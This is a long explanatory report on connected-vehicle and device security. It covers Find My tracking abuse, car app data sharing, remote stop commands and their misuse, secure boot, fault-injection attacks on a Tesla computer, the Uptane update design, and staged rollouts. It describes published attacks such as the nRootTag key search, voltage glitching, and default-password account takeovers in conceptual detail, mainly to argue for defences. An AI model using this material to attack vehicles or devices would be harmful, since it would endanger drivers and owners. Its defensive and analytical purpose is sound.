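In February 2025, researchers at George Mason University published nRootTag, an attack that makes Find My treat an ordinary Bluetooth device as a lost tag. The target could be a computer, a smart TV or a virtual-reality headset. The attacker first had to get a program running on it, but did not need administrator rights.

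A genuine tag derives its Bluetooth address from its current public key. A program without administrator rights usually can't change a device's address, so the researchers searched for a key pair that fitted the address the device already had. A Bluetooth address is 48 bits long, so the search covers roughly 100 trillion candidates. They rented hundreds of graphics processors and could find a match within minutes for a few dollars.

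The program then broadcast the matching public key. Nearby iPhones reported the computer's location as they would a lost tag's, and the attacker, who had the private key, could read the reports. The researchers said the attack worked about 90 percent of the time and could locate a computer to within about ten feet.

The iPhones had not been hacked. Their software failed to check whether the broadcast came from a device that belonged in the network. Apple changed this in updates released in December 2024, but iPhones without them can still report the tracked computer, and its owner depends on strangers to install the updates.

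### What 21 cars and 30 apps sent

Researchers at Northeastern University, working with the nonprofit Consumer Reports, measured where cars and their apps send data. Most of that data concerns the car and its owner, but the study also shows how hard it is to find out what information leaves a vehicle. The paper behind these results is probably *Privacy in the Rearview*, which co-author Sarah Gillespie's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) listed as under review in April.

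In tests described in Help Net Security's *Some car apps are slipping owners’ data to big tech companies* (2026), researchers connected cars to a Wi-Fi access point that recorded their traffic. They observed each car for 30 minutes untouched, 30 minutes while they used its doors, controls and menus, and 15 minutes while they drove it on private roads. They also drove 11 electric cars into a tent that blocks cellular signals, to see whether traffic would move to Wi-Fi. Seven of them sent traffic to new destinations.

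Over Wi-Fi, 19 of the 21 cars contacted at least one company other than their maker, and 11 contacted at least one domain linked to advertising, tracking or analytics. The Tesla Model 3 contacted 34 such domains, the most of any car. According to Cybernews' *Modern cars send data to advertisers and trackers, study finds*, only the Mercedes EQS and the Buick Envista kept to their makers' domains.

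Engadget's *Study finds many new cars share your data with third-party companies* reports that the Envista contacted no advertising or tracking companies on its own, but adding its phone app brought the number to 23. Of the 30 apps in the study, 28 contacted at least one advertising or analytics company.

The researchers could read much of the apps' traffic, and found seven that sent sensitive data to such companies.

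| App | Examples of data sent | Some of the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| myCadillac, myChevrolet, myBuick, myGMC | Vehicle identification number, owner's email address | Adobe, and for the number also Google, Meta and others |
| HondaLink | Vehicle identification number, precise location | Amplitude |
| MyNISSAN | Vehicle identification number, email address | Alchemer |
| Lincoln | Vehicle identification number | ContentSquare |

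A car keeps the same identification number for life, unlike a phone's advertising number, which people can reset. A company that receives the car's number from several sources can therefore combine their data into one record of the owner.

The makers that replied said the sharing matched their contracts with service providers. Only Honda changed its practice, stopping the app from sending locations to Amplitude and asking Amplitude to delete the data it had. The tests ended in August 2025, before the US Federal Trade Commission's January 2026 order restricting how GM shares driver data, so they do not show whether GM has complied.

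The researchers couldn't read the cars' own traffic, because every car rejected their altered certificates when they tried to place themselves between it and its server. This protects the car from attackers who try the same method, but it also prevents owners from checking what their cars send. The researchers could record each destination and the amount and timing of the data, but not whether it contained a map request or a video of the neighbors. They also couldn't intercept the built-in cellular connections, except on the Model 3, so they call their counts a lower bound. Digital Trends' *Car apps are sharing sensitive data* adds that a connection doesn't prove that anyone sold personal information.

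### False and forged reports

A plate reader can mistake an 8 for a B. If readers get 1 percent of plates wrong, a database that grows by 250 million sightings a month gains 2.5 million false ones each month. A correct reading can also identify the wrong person, because criminals sometimes copy the plate of a similar car.

Item-finding networks are open to a different kind of forgery. Someone can record a tag's broadcast in one city and replay it in another, where phones working normally will report that the tag is present. The encryption that hides the reporting phones' identities from the tag's owner also makes it harder to tell which reports are correct.

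Video used to be difficult to fake convincingly, but AI tools have made it easy. An attacker who controls a camera or the account that stores its clips may also be able to delete a real recording, leaving no footage to examine for signs of tampering.

Digital signatures help with some of this. A camera can sign each recording with a private key stored in its hardware, so that a court can detect any change. C2PA, a standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft and several camera makers, attaches such signed records to images and video. But as with V2X messages, a valid signature doesn't prove that the content is true. A camera will also sign a recording of a screen, for example. In 2025, a photographer found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure function could be used to sign an image the camera hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates. A signature also identifies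 the camera, which may discourage a witness who wants to stay anonymous.

Processing recordings on the device reduces how much data leaves it. A car could recognize that a pedestrian is crossing, brake, and discard the image without uploading it. This keeps the image from the maker's staff, but if the car saves the clip instead of discarding it, police could still obtain it with a warrant. If the car reports another driver by sending only its conclusion, such as "blue sedan, 92 miles per hour", that driver has no image with which to contest it.

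Data minimization means collecting and keeping no more than a purpose requires. It is the only one of these measures that limits thieves, staff and police, because none of them can take a recording that no longer exists. It also removes evidence that could help an innocent person. A robotaxi company that deleted all street video after an hour would protect thousands of passers-by, but it would have had no video to give the Los Angeles police when they were looking for the hit-and-run driver.

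## Commands that disable a vehicle or household device

Some companies can stop a car remotely, using functions they built for theft recovery, debt collection or fleet management. Anyone with the right login can use these functions without finding a security flaw. The limits on their use depend on who has a login and what the device checks before it acts.

### From a theft report to a stopped car

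A stop command's effect on a moving car depends on which part it acts on. A starter interrupter is a switch in the wiring to the starter motor. When the switch is open, the key can't start the engine, but an engine that is already running keeps going because it doesn't need the starter. A device that cuts the fuel or ignition also stops a running engine. The driver may then lose power steering and, after a few presses of the brake pedal, most of the brake assistance.

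OnStar, General Motors' connected service, can gradually slow a stolen car while it is moving or block its ignition once it has parked, according to *Your EV and Even Your Combustion Car Can Be Shut Off Remotely* in energysecurityfreedom, a newsletter critical of remote access. The full procedure has six steps.

1. The owner reports the theft to the police and calls OnStar.
2. An OnStar adviser confirms the report with the police and locates the car.
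3. Officers find the car, check that it is the right one, and tell the adviser that traffic conditions allow a slowdown.
4. The adviser sends the command over the cellular network to the telematics unit.
5. The engine computer reduces power, however hard the driver presses the accelerator. The steering and brakes keep working.
6. After the engine is off, the ignition block prevents a restart until OnStar lifts it.

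Police in Visalia, California, used OnStar's slowdown command in October 2009 to end the chase of a stolen Chevrolet Tahoe. People carry out the first three steps, and the car cannot confirm that they did, so an attacker who could send OnStar's commands could probably skip those steps.

Household devices have locks similar to those on phones. An iPhone that a thief has erased still requires the previous owner's password during setup, because Apple's servers have a record that it belongs to someone. Samsung can also block stolen televisions. When one connects to the internet, Samsung's servers compare its serial number with a list of stolen sets, and a match switches off all its functions. Samsung used this in 2021 after looters emptied one of its warehouses in South Africa. If Samsung blocked a television by mistake, the buyer could send proof of purchase to have it restored.

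| Function | Who can order it | Main check | Effect on a moving vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen-vehicle slowdown | The maker's staff, working with police | Theft report, with officers watching the car | Slows it gradually |
| Ignition block | The maker's staff, working with the owner or police | Theft report | None until the engine is off |
| Lender's starter interrupter | The lender or its contractor | Payment record | Normally none |
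| Fleet tracker with engine cut | Anyone logged in to the fleet's account | Password, and on some models a speed limit | Can stop it at low speed |
| Phone-style lock | The owner | Owner's account | Does not apply |
| Maker's block on an appliance | The maker | Serial number or the maker's own rules | Does not apply |

None of these functions needs vehicle AI.

### Lenders' switches

Lenders use starter interrupters mostly with borrowers who have poor credit. In 2014, the New York Times reported that about two million US vehicles had one. The devices are meant for parked cars, but some borrowers told the newspaper that their cars had shut down while idling or on the road.

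A stolen login is enough to misuse these devices. WIRED reported in 2010 that more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, had cars that wouldn't start or horns that wouldn't stop honking. A man laid off by the dealer had used a former colleague's account to disable the cars one by one. Lenders can also disable cars by mistake. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the loan servicer USASF, alleging that it had wrongly disabled borrowers' cars thousands of times.

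Rules differ by state. California requires dealers who lend directly to their customers to warn a borrower before disabling a car, and to provide a way to start it in an emergency for at least 24 hours afterwards.

Carmakers could also do this without an added device. According to *Did Ford Remotely Disabled a New Bronco Over One Late Payment?*, in the newsletter thecrudelife, Ford applied in 2021 for a patent on a system that would put growing pressure on borrowers who fell behind. It would first switch off comforts such as the air conditioning, then play unpleasant sounds, and finally lock the driver out. A self-driving car might drive itself to the lender. Ford later abandoned the application and said it had no plans to build the system.

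The newsletter also examines a viral video in which a man claims that Ford shut down his nearly new Bronco at highway speed over one missed payment. Ford has not confirmed this, and no police report or other independent evidence has appeared. Ford has an anti-theft function called Start Inhibit, but it only prevents a restart after the driver switches the engine off.

### What the 2019 tracker breach proved

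Fleet trackers often have weaker protection than carmakers' own systems. VICE's *Hacker Finds He Can Remotely Kill Car Engines* describes a breach of iTrack and ProTrack, two apps companies use to track their vehicles. Both gave every new customer the same default password. A hacker calling himself L&M tried it with millions of usernames and got into the accounts of customers who had never changed it.

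His claims went well beyond what VICE could confirm.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| He had customers' personal data | Four customers confirmed that their details were correct |
| He had entered more than 27,000 accounts | His own count |
| The apps could stop engines | A maker of compatible trackers and a South African reseller confirmed the function |
| He could stop hundreds of thousands of vehicles with one touch | None, and he said he had never stopped one |

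The tracker maker, Concox, said that customers could stop an engine only below 20 kilometers per hour. That limit rules out the worst crashes, but a car that stops on a railway crossing is still in danger. The reseller said that a technician had to enable the function during installation, so many of the vehicles may not have had it.

Klein (2019), in *Hacker Claims Ability to Remotely Shut Off Car Engines*, later wrote that the breach affected 27,000 cars, but VICE's figure is for accounts, and a single account can cover a whole fleet. ProTrack denied the breach but asked its customers to change their passwords.

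### A vacuum that stopped after its owner blocked its data

A maker can also disable a product that nobody has stolen. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that an engineer named Harishankar noticed his iLife A11 robot vacuum constantly sending logs and other data to its maker. He blocked the servers that received this data, but not the update servers. The vacuum worked for a while, then would not start.

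The service center found nothing wrong, because its technicians reset the software and connected the vacuum to an unrestricted network. It failed again within days of returning home. After this happened several times, the center refused further repairs, saying the warranty had expired. Harishankar then took the vacuum apart and found a command in its logs timestamped at the moment it had stopped. When he reversed the command, the vacuum started again.

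This is good evidence that a remote command disabled the vacuum, but it doesn't show why. Harishankar left open whether someone had disabled it to punish him or an automatic rule had done so because it had stopped sending data. The Tom's Hardware article includes no comment from iLife. A maker might want data from a robot for safety reasons, but it could have shown a message explaining why the vacuum had stopped. Harishankar eventually got the vacuum to run without the maker's servers.

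### The buses in the mountain

In the summer of 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested whether a manufacturer could remotely stop a bus. It took a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL into a disused mine, where no outside radio signal could interfere.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates and the VDL bus could not. Yutong also had access to its bus's control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras on both buses had no internet connection, so they could not send video.

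Ruter found a route by which a stop command might reach the buses, but its published findings do not mention anyone sending one. Press reports were less careful than those findings. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test showed Yutong could turn the buses off remotely. Electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) reports that a German outlet claimed 850 buses in Norway could be controlled from China.

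Yutong's reply only partly addresses this. electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports that the company denies anyone could control steering, braking or acceleration through its software. But Ruter's concern was the power supply, and a bus without power can't drive even if outsiders can't control its accelerator. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* adds that, according to Yutong, updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. That claim is harder to reconcile with Ruter's finding, though it may describe how Yutong uses its access rather than everything the access allows.

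The bus was easy to protect because all its outside traffic went through one connection. According to Bus-News, removing the SIM card disconnects the bus immediately. Ruter is also adding a firewall and a delay that lets its staff inspect updates before they reach the bus. It expects the next generation of buses to be harder to protect because their systems will be more closely integrated.

### The Porsches that would not start

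In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reports that engines shut down or received no fuel after the cars' factory-fitted anti-theft module, the Vehicle Tracking System, lost its satellite connection.

Nobody has established the cause. A representative of Rolf, Russia's largest dealer group, said that someone might have done it deliberately, but offered no evidence. Porsche had stopped deliveries to Russia in 2022, which made the suspicion easy to believe. Heise's *Porsche in Russia* reports that Porsche denied any involvement, and also mentions fewer and milder problems in Mercedes-Benz cars.

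According to Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert*, the module treated a loss of signal as an attempted theft and activated the immobilizer. It reacts this way because thieves use jammers to block trackers. Some owners got their cars running by rebooting or disabling the module, and others by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours. Those fixes are consistent with an automatic reaction inside the car, but they don't rule out a command from outside. Neither possibility explains why the signal disappeared.

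### Can one vehicle stop another?

No carmaker appears to sell a vehicle that accepts a stop command directly from another vehicle. V2X safety messages contain information rather than commands. A truck in a platoon brakes when the lead truck does, but its operator has agreed to this in advance.

SAE International's J3216 standard, which defines terms for cooperation between automated vehicles, includes a "prescriptive" class in which one party directs another's actions. In 2014, the civil-liberties group Statewatch published a plan by a network of European police technology services to develop a way to stop cars remotely. The EU did not subsequently require carmakers to fit this technology.

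In 2013, the British company e2v demonstrated a prototype transmitter that disrupted the electronics of an approaching car until the engine stopped. Because it works by interference, it would let one vehicle disable another without a command or credentials. It was designed for police and military use and tested on slow-moving vehicles.

Indirect methods are more realistic. Someone sitting in one car can use a phone to send another car a command through the back end if they own both cars or have taken over the other owner's account. The login-server flaws of 2026 would have allowed this, and the KARR anti-theft devices would have let a nearby phone keep a parked car from starting.

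Radio jamming can disable a car if its alarm treats a lost signal as a sign of theft, as the Porsche modules may have done. A jammer hidden in one parked car could then immobilize the cars around it. If the alarm ignores lost signals, a thief can use the same jammer to block a genuine stop command. A reasonable compromise is for the alarm to react only after a long loss of signal, and only by preventing a restart. The owner could override this with a PIN.

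People can also **provoke a safety stop**. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Any driver can make an automated car stop by braking in front of it or blocking its path, and false V2X braking data might do the same from a distance. A car that couldn't be stopped this way would be more dangerous. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 about driverless cars that entered emergency scenes and failed to respond to flares, flashing lights and cones.

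### Who benefits from a remote stop

The best argument for remote stopping is that police chases kill several hundred people a year in the United States, including bystanders, and slowing the fleeing car can end a chase before anyone crashes. A remote lock can also make stolen goods worthless. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, but couldn't use it because someone had locked it remotely.

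Lenders argue that starter interrupters let them lend to people they would otherwise turn down. The borrower accepts the device as a condition of the loan, but someone who needs a car to get to work may have little choice. If the lender disables the car by mistake, the borrower may lose a day's pay or miss a hospital appointment while trying to prove the error.

Disabling a vehicle to recover it from theft is easier to justify than disabling it to collect a debt, because the police can check the theft claim before anyone acts on it. A lender that disables a car relies on its own records in a dispute to which it is a party. The iLife case was worse because the owner knew of no dispute with the maker, and nobody told him why his vacuum had stopped.

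### Designing a safer stop command

A safer stop command would block the next start if the car is parked, and would never cut the engine while the car is moving. Instead, the engine computer can reduce power gradually while the steering, brakes and lights keep working. A car that slows by 2 kilometers per hour each second takes 50 seconds and nearly 700 meters to stop from 100 kilometers per hour. This gives other drivers time to react, but someone needs to watch the car because it may still end up somewhere dangerous.

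Two people should have to approve each command to disable a car, preferably from different organizations, such as the maker and the police. Each would sign the command with a separate private key, and the car would check both signatures. An intruder in the maker's servers could then produce only one of the two signatures.

The signed command should name one vehicle and one action, and include an expiry time and a number that the car accepts only once. These details prevent replay and make a copy useless against any other car. A stolen car in an underground garage may not receive the command before it expires, and in that case the approvers have to issue it again.

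A daily cap on stop commands limits the damage if both keys leak. Suppose a maker has 5 million connected cars and thieves take three in every 1,000 each year, or about 41 a day. If a separate signing computer issues at most 100 stop commands a day, it can handle ordinary thefts, but an attacker would need about 137 years to stop the whole fleet. Driverless taxis may need an exception, because their operator might have to stop all of them at once after discovering a dangerous fault. Using that exception should require more approvals than stopping one car, since it is the function an attacker would most want.

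The owner also needs a local override, such as removing the SIM card, which Ruter can do. A thief can remove a SIM card too, so an override for private cars might require a PIN or allow only a short emergency trip.

An audit log should record who ordered and approved each command, and why. Each entry can include a hash of the one before, so that deleting or changing an old entry leaves a visible mismatch. The log is most useful if an outside body holds a copy and the owner receives a notice. The owner should always receive this notice, though after a theft it may have to be delayed until the police have recovered the car.

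### The US "kill switch" law

Section 24220 of the US Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 requires a safety standard under which new passenger vehicles would have to detect impaired drivers. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, quotes the law's definition of the technology. It may monitor how a person drives, measure their blood alcohol, or do both. It must work passively, meaning without any action by the driver, and be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" if it detects impairment.

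Social media posts have described this as a switch that would let the government turn off any car from 2027. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject this claim. The law's definition requires no remote command and no message to the police. Even a critical column, Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), acknowledges that the law doesn't give the police or the federal government a button to shut down cars.

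The critics' case about errors is much stronger. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA estimates that even a system with 99.9 percent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes. The number would be higher if the system wrongly flagged one sober trip in 1,000, because it would then restrict about 227 million sober trips a year. The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. Even if the system caught nearly all of those, almost two-thirds of the trips it restricted would be sober.

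NHTSA adds that no available technology comes close to 99.9 percent. It also distinguishes between a car that has not yet moved and one already on the road, because stopping in a traffic lane could cause new crashes. A camera-based version would probably use vehicle AI to judge the driver, and an attacker who could falsify its result might keep the car from starting. NHTSA lists cybersecurity and privacy among the problems it still has to solve.

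The law required a final rule by November 2024. NHTSA missed that deadline and has no timeline, according to CBT News, and by late October 2026 it had not formally proposed a rule. Once the rule is final, carmakers will have at least two years to comply, so the requirement can't apply to 2027 models. On January 22, 2026, the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment that would have cut off money for the rule, according to Hoodline (2026). A separate bill to repeal the requirement remains in committee.

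### Orders to driverless fleets

Authorities have some power over driverless cars, which they exercise through the operator. Under a California law in force since July 2026, emergency officials can tell an operator to keep its cars out of an area, and the operator then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. A bill in Congress would introduce similar geofencing rules nationally, according to Mondaq.

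California added to this in September 2026 with Senate Bill 1246. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the law regulates where remote drivers work and how they are licensed, and requires operators to notify local governments of system-wide failures. It also creates local penalties for blocking emergency operations. Most of the law applies from July 2028.

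### The rule on Chinese and Russian technology

The US Commerce Department finalized a rule in January 2025 that restricts connected-vehicle technology from companies with ties to China or Russia. It covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, as well as automated driving software. The software ban starts with 2027 models and the hardware ban with 2030 models. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell connected cars in the United States from the 2027 model year, even if the cars are built there.

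Congress is considering a stricter law, the Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026. Four lawmakers announced a deal on its text in early December, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). National Herald's *US lawmakers agree on bill to ban China-linked vehicles from 2027* reports that, from January 1, 2027, the bill would ban vehicles designed or made mainly in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It also reports that the House text cites remote control of vehicles as one of the dangers.

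The bill would also bar carmakers in which Chinese investors hold 20 percent or more, a threshold that would fall to 15 percent in 2030. Mercedes-Benz, whose two large Chinese shareholders together own just under 20 percent, could continue to sell cars in the United States, according to BusinessToday's *US lawmakers move to block Chinese automakers from roads until 2042*. Starting in 2030, the Commerce Department could grant exemptions from the ownership test. On December 3, Stumpf wrote in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* that the House would vote the following week and that the bill needed a two-thirds majority.

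The 2025 rule reduces the risk that a foreign government could order a supplier to stop American cars, but it excludes vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds, so it would not cover a bus like the one Ruter tested. It also doesn't limit the stop functions that American companies build into their own cars, or prevent an attacker from stealing the logins used to control those functions.

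## Keeping software genuine and devices working

The safeguards on a stop command work only while the car runs the software its maker approved. Someone who replaces that software can remove the speed check, the second signature and the log. Makers therefore build in tamper-resistance, so that the hardware and software resist unauthorized changes or reveal them. A bad update or a server outage can also stop many devices on the same day, even when their software is genuine and no one has attacked them.

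### From the chip to the running system

Tamper resistance starts with a secret key that software can use but not read. A protected part of the chip holds the key and signs or decrypts data on request, but has no function for exporting the key. Copying the device's storage therefore doesn't copy the key that identifies the device.

The chip also begins secure boot, in which each start-up stage checks the next before running it. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) traced this chain in the infotainment computer of a Tesla Model 3.

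1. A small program that the chipmaker AMD built permanently into the chip runs first. It compares AMD's root key with a hash inside the chip.
2. Using that key, it checks the signature on a second loader in ordinary memory.
3. Further loaders check one another in turn, and the last one checks the core of Linux, the operating system.
4. Linux checks the system files as it reads them.

Checking every file at each start would take too long, so the last step uses a hash tree. The system divides the files into blocks, hashes each block, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. A change to any block changes that final hash. Checking one block in a million takes about 20 steps up the tree, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

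A signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the signed software, so an attacker could reinstall an old signed version and exploit its known flaw. To prevent this, a chip can store a minimum version number that can only increase. If the minimum is 7, the chip rejects version 6 even though its signature is valid.

PCs use a list of forbidden software for the same purpose. Binarly (2026), a security company, describes a flawed program with a valid signature that could bypass secure boot on any PC that accepted the signing key. Microsoft added 14 entries to the list in response. Binarly also describes a private key that had been on the code-sharing site GitHub for six months. A minimum version number doesn't help in that case, because anyone with the key can sign new software.

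Remote attestation lets a server check from outside which software a device started. As each stage starts, the chip adds its hash to a running value *R*, where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two numbers end to end:

new R = H(old R ‖ H(next stage))

Changing any stage changes the final value, *R*. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it together with *R*, and the server compares *R* with the value for approved software. The random number prevents an old signed response from being reused. A robotaxi company could use this check to keep a car with altered software off the road.

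Attestation at start-up does not detect an attacker who later breaks into a running program without changing the stored files. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) proposes attesting a car's control computers while they are running. Both kinds of attestation depend on the protected key, since anyone who extracts it may be able to pass off a modified device as genuine.

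### A brief drop in voltage

Werling and colleagues wanted administrator control of the Model 3's infotainment computer. Any file they changed would no longer match the hash tree, and changing the expected hash would invalidate the stage that contained it. Each earlier stage posed the same problem, so they attacked the chip's first check.

The researchers briefly lowered the chip's supply voltage while it checked the root key, a technique called fault injection, or glitching. Most such faults are useless or crash the computer, but a well-timed one made the chip accept a key it should have rejected. The researchers could then run their own versions of the later stages.

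They used this control to turn on the rear seat heaters, which Tesla sold as a paid feature. They also extracted the credentials that identify the car to Tesla's servers, along with the keys to the encrypted user data. That data could include contacts, visited locations and Wi-Fi passwords.

No software update can remove the weakness from the chip. The changed settings survived a restart, but the researchers had to repeat the glitch each time the computer started. A separate gateway chip also limited their control, because it stored the car's configuration and accepted changes to some settings only with a valid signature. Changing the seat heater setting did not yet require a signature in the test car, but Tesla told the researchers that it had added this requirement in a late 2022 release.

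Katze (2025), in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, later presented a flaw in the permanent start-up program of Nvidia's Tegra X2 chip. The flaw affects every chip of that type, including those in the Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers that run Tesla's driving software, and Nvidia cannot patch it. An attacker can use it to run their own code on the computer, but needs a physical connection because the attack works through a USB recovery mode. The work does not demonstrate a way to take over a passing car.

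Public testing gives some idea of how hard it is to get secure boot right. Raspberry Pi, a British computer maker, invited people to break the secure boot of its RP2350 chip. The challenge had produced five attacks by the time it ended in January 2025, according to the program of the conference where Katze spoke.

An attacker may be able to bypass secure boot without glitching the chip. ONEKEY's *Secure Boot Bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux* describes a flaw in a start-up script on Nvidia's Jetson computers, which robots and drones use. The script was genuine and passed every check, but the researchers could make it run their commands. Nvidia was able to patch the flaw because it was in replaceable software.

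### What physical access changes

Many people have access to the hardware, although attacks that require this access are often dismissed. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Access to the car's computer |
|---|---|
| Owner | Unlimited time with their own car, and can buy spare parts |
| Workshop | Hours to days, with tools |
| Stranger | Minutes to hours with someone else's car |
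| Analyst with a spare part | Unlimited time with a computer of the same type |
| Remote intruder | Only what software can reach |

The analyst is most dangerous when many cars share a secret key, because one computer from a scrapyard may be enough to attack all of them, much as one app revealed the key to every KARR device. If each car has its own key, the analyst obtains only the key of the scrapped car. A maker can often prevent even this by storing only a public key in the car, which is useless to a thief.

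An owner might seem harmless as an attacker, but one who removes a truck's speed limiter puts other people at risk.

According to Breier and Hou, glitching equipment costs tens of dollars for voltage attacks and a few hundred dollars for electromagnetic ones. They also examined ten published attacks on automotive components. Seven involved a debug port or a programming, boot, diagnostic or update function, and four attacked the encryption itself (one did both). Breier and Hou chose the ten studies themselves, and all ten attacks succeeded, so these numbers don't show how often such attacks fail.

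Carmakers may also underestimate these attacks because of how they score them. One method in their ISO/SAE 21434 standard multiplies four numbers that represent the attack route (*V*), its complexity (*C*), the privileges it needs (*P*) and the user's involvement (*U*):

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

For a physical attack, *V* is 0.20. The other three numbers multiply to 0.556 when the attack is otherwise as easy as possible, so *E* is at most 0.91. The method rates anything up to 1.05 as "very low" feasibility, so an open debug port that exposes the key to a whole fleet gets the same rating as a key inside a well-tested security chip. Breier and Hou propose giving hardware no credit for resistance until someone has produced evidence of it.

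An attack that starts with physical access to one device can also spread to others without further physical access. iTnews' *Researchers chain Tesla charger bug into a four-vendor EV worm* (2026) describes a demonstration that began with one cable connection to a Tesla wall charger. Without any further human action, the malicious software moved over Wi-Fi to an Alpine infotainment unit, and the attack ended by taking control of two chargers of different brands.

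### Two servers that must agree

Secure boot accepts any software with the right signature, so whoever can sign updates can control the device. PT Security's *Hacking an e‑bike* (2026) describes how two researchers signed their own software for electric motorcycles from Zero Motorcycles. Their test program used the motorcycle's built-in modem to contact an outside server.

Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, reduces this risk by splitting signing between two servers. The Image repository holds the approved software, and the Director repository selects which version each car should install. The Director has to sign instructions on demand, so its key needs to be online. Staff can keep the Image repository's most important keys offline, for example on a device in a safe that they connect only for a release.

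Suppose a supplier has corrected the software in a car's brake computer.

1. The supplier signs the new software and sends it to the carmaker.
2. The carmaker adds it to the Image repository, along with a list of the other software it works with.
3. The Director looks up what a particular car is running and signs an instruction to install the new version.
4. The car's main update computer downloads the software and checks that both servers' signed descriptions match it.
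5. The brake computer makes at least a shorter check of its own before installing it.

Each server has four signing roles with separate keys.

| Role | What it signs | What this helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | Each file's hash and size | Altered software |
| Snapshot | Which versions were released together | A combination of versions that don't work together |
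| Timestamp | Whether there is anything new | An attacker passing off an old release as the latest |

TUF, the general update framework that Uptane builds on, recommends keeping the root key offline because it is the hardest to replace. The timestamp key can stay online because it is needed often for signing and a thief can do less with it.

An attacker normally needs both the Director's key and the Image repository's key to install malicious software on a car. A thief with only the Director's key can choose what cars install, but only from software that the Image repository has also signed, and cars can reject older versions by their version numbers. The Image repository's key alone lets a thief sign malicious software but not instruct any car to install it. The brake computer is a possible weak point because its shorter check may cover only the Director's signature. Someone who had the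 Director's key and also controlled the car's main update computer might get malicious software past that check.

Uptane does not cover malicious code that someone adds to the software before the maker signs it. A signature also cannot show whether the maker's own software works.

### The update that cut a Jeep's drive power

On October 10, 2025, Stellantis sent an over-the-air update to Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Electrek reports that some owners suddenly lost power while driving, and that others needed a tow. Several dealers didn't know about the update.

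NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) traces the fault to software in the telematics unit. Incomplete communication between that unit and the hybrid system's control computer could make the control computer restart. A restart during driving could cause the car to lose drive power without warning.

Gateways are meant to protect this connection between the modem and the engine, but filtering out malicious messages doesn't help when the fault is an incomplete exchange between two genuine computers. The computer that drives the wheels should keep working if the telematics unit fails.

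The recall covered 24,238 vehicles. By October 14, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. The manufacturer had 111 customer assistance records, 69 field reports and 55 other service records, some of which may concern the same cars. It knew of no accidents or injuries. It opened an investigation on October 14, the day NHTSA called, and decided on a recall two days later. Its temporary fix was a change to a back-end setting, which reached the cars over the same connection that had delivered the fault.

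### Releasing to a few cars first

A staged release can limit the damage from a bad update. Suppose an update disables 0.5 percent of the cars that receive it. If the maker sends it to one million cars at once, 5,000 stop working. If the maker sends it to 1 percent of them first and halts when the failures appear, only 50 stop working.

| Cars updated before the halt | Failures at 0.5 percent | Failures at 0.01 percent |
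|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 100 |

The first stage would probably reveal the more common fault but could easily miss the rare one. If the rare fault affects 0.01 percent of cars, the chance that none of the first 10,000 fails is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A second stage of 100,000 cars would almost certainly include some failures.

The maker also has to wait long enough between stages for faults to show up. Reports of the Jeep fault arrived over four days, so after an hour the maker might have seen very few of them. But when the update repairs a security flaw, waiting leaves the other 990,000 cars vulnerable. A flaw that attackers are already using may justify shorter waits.

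A second copy of its software can help a car recover from a failed update. The Tesla computer that Werling and colleagues studied has two copies of its system files. With this design, the updater can write the new version over the inactive copy and restart from it. If the new version doesn't start properly, the device goes back to the old one.

Returning to an earlier copy of the software conflicts with the protection against old versions. If a device raises its minimum version number too early, it can't go back to the earlier copy when the new version fails. The updater should raise the number only after the new version has worked for a while. If a fault appears later, the maker can release the old software again under a higher version number, provided it has no serious security flaw.

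A spare copy may not help with a fault like the Jeep's, which could appear only after the car had started and driven off. To handle such a fault, a device needs a safe mode, a reduced set of functions that doesn't depend on the part that failed. A car in safe mode might lose its navigation and remote unlocking but still drive slowly to the side of the road.

### Beds that overheated during a server outage

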